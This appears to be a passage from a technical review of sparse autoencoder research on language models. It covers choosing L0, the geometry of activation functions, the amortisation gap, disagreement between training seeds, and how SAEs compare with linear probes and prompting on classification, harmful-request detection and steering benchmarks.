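The evidence for each of the 2024 variants was largely plots of reconstruction error against L0, in which the better SAE has a lower error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could place a latent at every point in the space and reconstruct everything perfectly, without finding any structure. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that even at ordinary sizes, a wrong dictionary can score better on this measure than the true one.

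Their smallest experiment used five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents gained a negative component instead.

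They also prove that training has a reason to leave the correct dictionary. Suppose that features i and j are both active, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit on active latents excludes latent j. The reconstruction then lacks feature j entirely. If latent i tilts slightly towards j, by an amount ε, it restores part of the missing feature and the squared error drops by about

2ε mᵢmⱼ

On all other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. So the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error if any input has more active features than the SAE allows.

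The proof doesn't quite match the experiments. It covers SAEs without offsets and implies that latents should take on a positive part of any feature that sometimes occurs with their own. In the experiments, latents took on a negative part of negatively correlated features and no part of uncorrelated ones. This is probably because the trained SAEs had offsets. An offset can supply the average contribution of the missing features, so the latents can reduce the error further only by using correlations.

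A larger experiment had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and restricted to the same L0. A plot of error against L0 would therefore have favored the trained SAE over the correct dictionary.

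The errors caused by too low an L0 also persisted after L0 was raised. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many incorrect features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct ones. Raising L0 late in training is therefore not a fair test of whether the earlier value was too low.

### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the dictionary. If several latents each contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. They therefore train SAEs with many values of L0, calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents in each, and look for the L0 at which this average is lowest.

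With the 50 artificial features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. The method still worked approximately with the features compressed into 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum was at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on the dictionary size, and a researcher who enlarges the dictionary to rescue a failed test may have to raise L0 as well.

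Results for language models were less clear. For one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the curve had a distinct minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was almost flat over a wide range, so the researchers used the "elbow", the point just before similarity rises steeply at low L0. In both models the elbow was at an L0 of about 200, and the SAEs also did best there on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Most public SAEs with a recorded L0 were below 100. If 200 is about right for these models, many published failures come from SAEs that were too sparse to learn the correct features.

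In the first-letter task on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at a lower L0, 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. They warned against treating these ranges as optimal because the results differed between letters. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, so the right L0 may depend on which features a researcher is looking for.

A single average may not suit all latents in the same SAE. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents in a BatchTopK SAE were firing too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold separately, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

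The similarity measure also relies on an assumption, since the proof that mixing increases it assumes perpendicular features. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the dictionary with the least similarity need not be the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other evaluations when available. Someone planning a test can use it to narrow the range of L0 beforehand, but not to choose a single value.

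### The geometry behind each activation function

The activation function determines when a latent fires, which limits the concepts it can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the activations with the concept from those without it. Whether a TopK latent is active also depends on the other latents, so its region can have a more complicated shape, made up of wedges that extend from a point. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which assumes that all concepts are equally complex.

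These assumptions go beyond the linear sparse feature hypothesis. The three features A, B and C in the plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and at most two active at once, are enough to show this. Suppose that a ReLU latent with weights w and offset c fires exactly when B is active, and let s be the dot product of w with B's direction. The latent has to get these inputs right:

- With no active features, the reading is c, so c ≤ 0.
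- With A and C active at strength 1, the activation points exactly away from B. The reading is c − s and must not be positive, so s ≥ c.
- With B at strength 0.4 and either A or C at strength 1, both readings must be positive. They add up to 2c − 0.2s, so s < 10c.

Since c is not positive, 10c is no greater than c, so s cannot be both at least c and less than 10c. Neither a ReLU latent nor a JumpReLU latent can detect B correctly on all these inputs, even though the features are linear, sparse and in superposition.

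TopK with k = 2 does better when two features are active. Of the readings along A, B and C, those for the two active features are always the highest, so with a suitable offset TopK selects the right pair. But with that offset it also activates a second latent when only one feature is active. So each rule fails on some inputs that the other handles correctly.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the limits on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In a plane, they placed some clusters close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK latents did only moderately well on both.

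In a second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters. This supports the reasoning behind BatchTopK, although the experiment did not include BatchTopK itself.

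The researchers also built an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent has a location in activation space and fires according to how close the activation is to that location relative to the other latents' locations. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. Its best latents also matched the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and in the image model DINOv2 they matched the ten image classes better than the other SAEs' best latents did. But all these concepts were mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. A method that assigns activations to nearby locations suits such data, but the linear sparse feature hypothesis is mainly about activations that combine several features at once.

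### Wrong function or wrong hypothesis

A low score for a ReLU latent can therefore be caused by the activation function or be evidence against the hypothesis, and the score alone does not show which. In the example with A, B and C, the hypothesis is true and the activation function causes the low score. A cluster near the origin, however, may differ from a cluster further out in distance rather than direction. The hypothesis treats distance along a direction as the strength of a feature, so it does not fit a concept that exists only at one distance. In that case, the low score counts against the hypothesis, at least for that concept.

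A linear probe can sometimes show whether the activation function explains an SAE's failure to detect a concept, because a probe, like a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, divides the space with a flat boundary. If a probe detects the concept well, such a latent could in principle detect it too. The geometry of the activation function then cannot explain the failure, although absorption, a wrong L0 or a small dictionary still might. In the first-letter experiments, the probe succeeded, and absorption explained at least some of the SAE's misses. If the probe also fails, the concept may be nonlinear, or it may be a linear feature that no flat boundary can detect because of interference.

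Success with a different activation function can also be hard to interpret, because the new function may change more than an auxiliary assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. With directions, a reconstruction can extend as far as the latents' strengths take it, whereas with points it has to lie between the points that the active latents represent. SpaDE treats concepts as points, since its latents' strengths always add up to one. A researcher who uses SpaDE to find a concept that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all miss has therefore replaced the assumption that features are directions of variable strength, which is part of the hypothesis under test. Switching from ReLU to TopK keeps that assumption, so success with TopK could still rescue the hypothesis.

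## The optimizer and the encoder

An SAE can fail to find features even with the right layer, dictionary size and sparsity setting. Researchers often blame bad training, which can mean any of three faults. Training may end at a solution with a higher loss than the best one. The one-pass encoder may be unable to compute the correct strengths. Or the SAE may have learned the wrong directions. Wrong directions can result from either of the first two faults or from an objective whose best solution is itself wrong, so finding them does not identify their cause.

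### Coding one activation at a time

The usual way to separate these faults is to compare the encoder with a method that works out the strengths for each activation from scratch. One such method is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It takes a dictionary D as given and looks for the list of strengths h that minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_F|)

FISTA starts with all strengths at zero. At each step it measures how far the unexplained part of the activation extends along each direction, adjusts the strengths accordingly, and moves them all slightly towards zero. With a fixed dictionary this loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and the starting point does not matter.

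In the example of three features in the plane, a single reading followed by a ReLU missed B when A had strength 1 and B had strength 0.4. A basic version of the algorithm, with a negligible penalty, a step size of ⅔ and no negative strengths, estimates 0.53 for A and 0 for B after one step. The second step gives 0.71 and 0.11, because subtracting part of A makes the reading for B positive. After ten steps the estimates are 0.99 and 0.39.

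On artificial data, where the true directions are known, three comparisons separate the faults:

| Comparison | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Loss of the trained SAE and of an SAE built from the true directions | If the true directions give a lower loss, training did not reach the best solution. If they give a higher one, the objective is at fault. |
| The SAE's encoder and FISTA, both using the true dictionary | If FISTA does better, the encoder is at fault. |
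| FISTA with the true dictionary and with the SAE's | If the true dictionary does better, the SAE's directions are wrong. |

### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call the use of a shared one-pass function like the encoder amortised inference, because one round of training replaces a separate calculation for every input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with using the best strengths for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

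O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the standard encoder is not expressive enough when features outnumber dimensions and any two features can occur together. Suppose a latent gives the right strength for its feature both when the feature occurs alone and when a second feature occurs with it. The encoder is linear up to the activation function, so the second feature must contribute zero to that latent's reading. The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond only to its own feature. That requires at least as many dimensions as features. The proof uses a ReLU, but this step also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, which leave the readings of active latents unchanged.

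The theorem requires exact strengths for every possible combination of features. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, an encoder can still be approximately right on most inputs, so the size of the gap has to be measured experimentally. Their experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They paired each true feature with a latent and averaged the correlations between the paired strengths, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale.

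With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the strengths for each sample scored highest. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, the best was sparse coding, an older method that alternates between optimising the strengths for each sample and updating the directions. Its strengths scored over 10% higher than the SAE's, and its directions were about 10% better.

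O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and scored a sample of latents using automatic descriptions, much as Cunningham and colleagues did. The median F1 score was 0.83 with the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 with both the standard encoder and sparse coding, though they suspect they tuned sparse coding poorly. They conclude that interpretable latents don't require simple encoders. This only partly answers Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger method might find features the network itself cannot access, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

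### The true dictionary and the learned one

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran FISTA first with the true dictionary and then with one learned by an SAE. The artificial activations usually had ten active features, with random strengths between 0 and 1. Recovery was scored by the same kind of average correlation.

| Dictionary | Method for the strengths | Score |
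|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.83 |
| Learned by an SAE | the SAE's encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned with FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95, but 0.3 with 10,000 features |

They conclude that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the bottleneck. The SAE's directions already had the right lengths, and adjusting those lengths further changed nothing, so the error was in where the directions pointed.

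This is consistent with the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues showed that the encoder is suboptimal when the dictionary is correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that a better method for the strengths hardly helps when the dictionary is wrong. O'Neill and colleagues had also seen this in their experiment with unknown dictionaries, where optimising the strengths with the SAE's dictionary gave about the same score as the SAE's own encoder.

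The comparison also doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause, because the encoder affects which directions the SAE learns. In the plane example, suppose A and B are both active at strength 1. Even if the SAE starts with the true directions, a one-pass reading gives each latent a strength of 0.5, which leaves half the activation unexplained. The next training step reduces this error by turning A's direction towards B and B's towards A. When A occurs alone, there is no error, so training doesn't turn its direction back. If A occurs with B more often than with C, the turns towards B and C don't cancel, and the dictionary drifts away from the true directions. Replacing the encoder after training cannot undo this. Results from O'Neill and colleagues support this explanation, since their hidden-layer encoder learned directions about 10% better than the SAE's with the same kind of decoder.

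The penalty may also have caused the SAEs to learn the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the SAEs with a coefficient of 0.0001 and ran FISTA with 0.1. They later varied FISTA's coefficient, which raised some scores from about 0.25 to 0.4, but they did not vary the coefficient for the SAEs. In the smaller experiments, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents on each input, so they were hardly sparse. TopK, which needs no penalty, did far better with 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored about 0.87 even on combinations of features missing from its training data.

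With 5,000 features, TopK also failed, and so did dictionary learning with FISTA. There may have been too little data. These experiments used 5,000 training samples with ten active features each, so each feature occurred only about ten times on average. The researchers tested up to 100,000 samples, but only with 100 features.

A stronger encoder can also be badly trained. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the encoder an extra layer and withheld one pair of features from training. The encoder was nearly perfect on the training pairs, but it encoded the withheld pair as one of them. A test on new combinations of features can therefore fail because of the encoder, even if the encoder passed every test on combinations from training.

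### The diffuse phase

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested when SAEs recover known features and when they merge them, and found neither outcome. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight active on average. In some settings, a share of the features occurred only when a parent feature did. The plan covers 165 combinations of the share of these nested pairs, the L1 coefficient and the dictionary size, and the preprint reports ten of them, each with 20 random starts.

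None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but for a typical feature, the most similar latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Recovery required 0.95. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

Longer training did not help. In the setting with the highest median similarity, doubling the number of updates raised the median from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also ran 3,300 SAEs over all 165 combinations with a faster and more common version of the optimizer, and again found neither recovery nor merging. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered all 256 features. In the best setting, 4.6% of features had a matching latent of their own.

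The results contradict the simple assumption that a trained SAE finds the best solution that theorists describe. For two nested features and exact coding, that solution merges the features. Plascencia trained one-pass encoders on hundreds of features, and did not establish whether the encoder, the number of features, the amount of data or the path of training explains the difference. Training an SAE from the true directions and a comparison with FISTA would have helped to identify the cause.

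The sparsity setting is another possible cause. The SAEs had between 75 and 123 latents active on an average input, more than the 64 dimensions of the space, though the count includes extremely weak activations. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without finding the features. The largest L1 coefficient was 0.01. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which used weaker features, FISTA with the true dictionary did best at about 0.1 to 0.5. However, the SAEs matched the true features best at 0.003 and less well at 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not have helped.

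The task was also close to the limit of what any method could do. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA needs about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions to recover k active features out of n. Recovering eight active features out of 256 takes about 55 dimensions, a little below the 64 available, but recovering ten takes about 65. In the setting without nested pairs, more than a quarter of inputs have ten or more active features. The diffuse phase is a reason not to treat good reconstruction as recovery, but it gives little idea of how often SAEs fail on easier data.

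### Local minima and dead latents

An SAE's loss is not convex, because training adjusts the directions and the strengths together. Some of its many minima are harmless because they differ only in how the latents are numbered. The harmful ones are spurious minima, where no small change lowers the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Theorems about ReLU autoencoders offer limited reassurance because, according to O'Neill and colleagues, many assume that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary, whereas real SAEs usually start from random values.

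Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the directions of a trained TopK SAE as the starting point for FISTA-based dictionary learning with 100 features. The score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. From random directions, it started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Dictionary learning therefore did not get stuck at the SAE's solution, but the SAE's own training could still have.

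Dead latents are a clearer case of training getting stuck. A ReLU latent whose reading is negative on every input always outputs zero, so it receives no gradient, like an unused TopK latent. To fix this, researchers often reset such latents to new random directions during training.

O'Neill and colleagues did this every 15,000 steps on GPT-2, and 11% of the SAE's latents were still dead at the end. The share was 22% with the hidden-layer encoder, although that version reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable latents. A high share of dead latents therefore need not mean the rest are bad. Sparse coding had no dead latents, but this is partly by definition, because its strengths were never exactly zero.

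Dead latents shrink an SAE's working dictionary, as in the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. A failure that seems to be evidence against a large dictionary may therefore be evidence against a much smaller one.

### Different seeds, different latents

If training always reached a unique best solution, SAEs with different random starting values would learn the same latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to two different seeds. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order, and paired the latents of one with those of the other. Only 42% were shared, meaning that matching by encoder direction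 and matching by decoder direction both gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

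Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, but they did not test this. Their other results point to several causes. Longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that some SAEs had not finished learning, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. The earlier positive results came from smaller dictionaries with ReLU.

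Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents disappear when the seed changes. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed between them. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure is higher partly because they compared only decoder directions, and their model, layer and dictionary size also differed. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never.

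The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Their individual directions changed between seeds, but together they occupied much the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often represent the same region with different sets of directions. However, some overlap between seeds is unsurprising because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents.

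The amount of training data seems to matter as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The share of latents matching the reference rose from 2% to 29% for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 47% for ReLU SAEs. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its latents settle.

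Two details make these percentages hard to interpret. The researchers say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. Using each activation once, in batches of 2,048, would take about 2,400 steps for the smallest amount of data and 244,000 for the largest, so the effect could come from training length. Also, two of the three matched pairs in their list of examples have the same index in both SAEs. This is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values, in which case SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree less.

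### When instability counts against unique features

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will agree as the data grow if four conditions hold: the SAEs have the same objective, their samples represent the same distribution, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the numbering of latents. Disagreement is therefore another case of Duhem's problem, since it shows that at least one condition fails but not which one.

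Comparing the losses of the two SAEs can help explain why they disagree. If one has a clearly higher loss on the same data, it has not reached the best solution, and the disagreement may come only from training. If the disagreement shrinks with more training or data, that also suggests training is the cause. Two SAEs with equally low losses and different latents would be a more serious problem, because the objective would score them equally. But the objective itself could still be at fault, since the diffuse phase shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly and still miss features that the experimenter put in the data.

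Two different dictionaries of the same size would count against unique features in the network if both reconstructed every activation exactly, with no more active latents than the true number. By the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, either the strict hypothesis would then be false or the features would not occur in enough combinations. No published pair of SAEs on a language model comes close to exact reconstruction at a known true sparsity, so existing seed comparisons cannot provide this evidence.

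These results do count against the more practical claim that one training run is enough to list the network's features. Paulo and Belrose draw roughly this conclusion, and it holds whatever causes the disagreement between runs.

To learn more about the network itself, researchers need to know how much SAEs trained with different seeds differ when unique features certainly exist. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which the true features occupied few dimensions. SAEs recovered the space these features spanned but not the individual features, so they were unstable even though the features were real. If SAEs differ as much across seeds on realistic artificial data as on a language model, the differences are no reason to doubt that the model has unique features.

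Agreement between seeds is also limited evidence. In each of Plascencia's ten settings, all 20 SAEs ended in the diffuse phase with nearly the same loss, and none recovered the features correctly.

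## The step from recovered features to useful ones

The failures that most reduced interest in SAEs were on practical tasks. In 2025, three teams compared SAEs with simpler methods at classifying text, recognising harmful requests and steering a model's output, and the SAEs did worse each time. Such a result counts against the linear sparse feature hypothesis only if a dictionary of the network's true features would have done well on the same task. This usefulness assumption is part of the assumption about evaluation, but it needs separate treatment because it could be false even if an SAE had recovered every feature.

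### What a perfect dictionary could do

Suppose an SAE has found every true direction and strength. Leaving out the offset, a linear probe with weights w computes

w · x = (w · d₁)a₁ + (w · d₂)a₂ + … + (w · dₙ)aₙ

The output of a linear probe on the activation is a linear function of the feature strengths. A probe trained on all the true strengths could therefore match any linear probe on the activation, given enough examples. It might not do better, though, and a handful of strengths might not be enough.

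Researchers usually give the SAE probe only a few latents, which adds the assumption that the concept corresponds to a few features. If it doesn't, the SAE probe can do worse than a linear probe even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose that harmful requests come in 20 equally common kinds, that each kind has its own feature, and that the network has no general feature for harm. The best single latent then detects 5% of harmful requests. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, is 0.525, barely above chance. Sixteen latents reach 0.90. A linear probe can reach 1 with a direction that has the same dot product with all 20 features, as long as other features interfere little.

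Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a simpler reason to expect classifiers to do worse with SAEs than with the original activations. A reconstruction contains less information for the classifier to use. This is correct for a classifier with unlimited data, but with few or unreliable examples, a representation that drops irrelevant detail could still do better, which is why the first of the three studies concentrated on difficult conditions.

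### Classification with scarce or unreliable data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They read the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the activation itself and four other standard methods.

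A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They then compared the test scores of the two choices. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score.

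The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in either case. SAE probes also didn't help when the researchers flipped up to half of the labels, although here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

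One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The AUC would be the same whether the SAE missed a feature that covers both languages or correctly found a separate feature that the network has for the English phrase.

The researchers also asked a language model to rank latents by relevance so that they could drop the misleading ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another. The AUC had fallen by much more when the text changed, so misleading latents were not the main problem.

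In another case, incorrect labels partly explained a latent's low score. The latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its AUC was only 0.76 on a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of its apparent errors were sentences that really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were about equal overall.

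Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that their results show "fundamental limitations in current SAE methodologies", and they attribute some earlier successes to weak baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Combining latents from all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use all tokens. They also concede that even true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, which casts doubt on the usefulness assumption itself.

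Their other comparisons help show which settings may have hurt performance. Dictionary size made little difference. Performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, but the trend could have been due to chance. A higher L0 helped, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most public SAEs are too sparse, but the main experiments already used the highest L0 available at each size.

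### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes for a task that mattered to them in practice, recognising harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which are texts added to try to get around a model's safety training. Other requests looked harmful but were made harmless by an instruction, such as one to count the words. The training set had 4,046 examples. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and instructions that were not in the training data.

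The team expected a probe on a few SAE latents to generalize to new data better than an ordinary linear probe on the activations, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns. The ordinary probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. The best single latent scored lower. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalized to new data less well than the ordinary probe.

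The team first suspected that the chat model's SAEs had missed features specific to conversations, because Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user messages. It trained new SAEs on real conversations with the model, and also continued training the old SAEs on those conversations. Both changes improved the scores, and in some cases the best single latent scored almost as well as the ordinary probe, but neither change closed the gap. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to the SAE's training text made no significant difference.

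This was a fair way to handle a failure, because the explanation predicted that conversations would help, and they did. The training text was therefore part of the problem. Information lost in reconstruction may explain the remaining gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents, scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on new data. With the repaired SAE, the drop on new data was still 0.039, so both SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly on new data.

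The team blamed the SAEs available at the time, which it thought had not learned the concepts this task needed. It left open whether the network has a feature for harmful intent that the SAEs failed to learn, or whether it has no such feature and the linear probe combined many others. In the example with 20 kinds of harm, five latents would reach an AUC of only 0.625. In the team's experiment, five latents were nearly enough on familiar data. This is some evidence against the probe having combined very many features, although the training prompts may have covered few kinds of harm.

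In a discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks rejected the usefulness assumption for this task. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, replied that he would have accepted a score close to the probe's, but that a large gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He treated two possibilities alike, that the SAEs are bad and that harmful intent is not a true concept of the network. Either is a reason not to use SAEs for this task, but only the first is a fault in the SAEs. The team came to doubt that even an optimal SAE should be expected to beat a linear probe on new data.

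Smith and colleagues found some use for the SAEs. A latent for question marks separated harmless from harmful prompts well, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this difference before the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs generally do worse than other methods when the researcher names the concept beforehand, and do well when the aim is to discover unknown concepts. But Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced similar discoveries with logistic regression, so the advantage may be small. Success at discovery also shows only that latents are informative, which they can be without matching the network's features.

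### Steering with AxBench

In the third study, *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested control of the model's output as well as detection. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They steered the model towards a concept by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

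| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled examples to choose the latent closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the probe. Most of that gap therefore came from poor matching of latents to concepts rather than a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues had already suspected a problem with the automatic descriptions of latents, calling the SAEs' poor performance "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability".

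The steering column is more awkward for the usefulness assumption. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, and choosing a better-detecting latent did not improve steering at all. A simple case shows how this can happen. Let two features have directions p and q of length one, with a dot product of 0.6. A probe that reads the first feature without interference from the second can use the weights

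w = p − 0.6q

because w · (ap + bq) = 0.64a, whatever b is. But adding w to the activation adds the first feature *and removes some of the second*. For steering, p itself would be the right direction. The difference between average activations recovers p if the second feature is equally common in both sets of examples, which may be why this method detected about as well as the probe and steered better.

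This argument shows that steering and detection can require different directions even when the features are linear, so a low steering score is weak evidence about whether the network represents the concept along a direction. The argument does not excuse the SAEs' low steering scores, because an SAE's decoder direction is meant to be p. Prompting is an especially demanding baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

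### Better steering from better selection

Two replies improved the steering scores of Gemma Scope SAEs without retraining them. In the first, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the text that activates a latent may be a poor guide to the latent's effect on the output. They list the words that a latent's direction would favour if the model converted it straight into a prediction. They then amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether those words become more likely. The result is the latent's output score. Latents in early layers usually scored near zero, and high scores appeared mostly in late layers.

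On the larger Gemma model, dropping latents with an output score below 0.1 gave the following steering results:

| Setting | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the replication, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the replication, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 as reported in *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting as reported in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

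Scores are about three times as high as in the original benchmark, but much of the improvement came before any selection. At layer 31, repeating the experiment raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection added only 0.083. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge may explain the first increase. The filtered averages also appear to include only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the baselines' averages include all concepts. If the discarded concepts were harder for every method, the comparison favors the SAEs.

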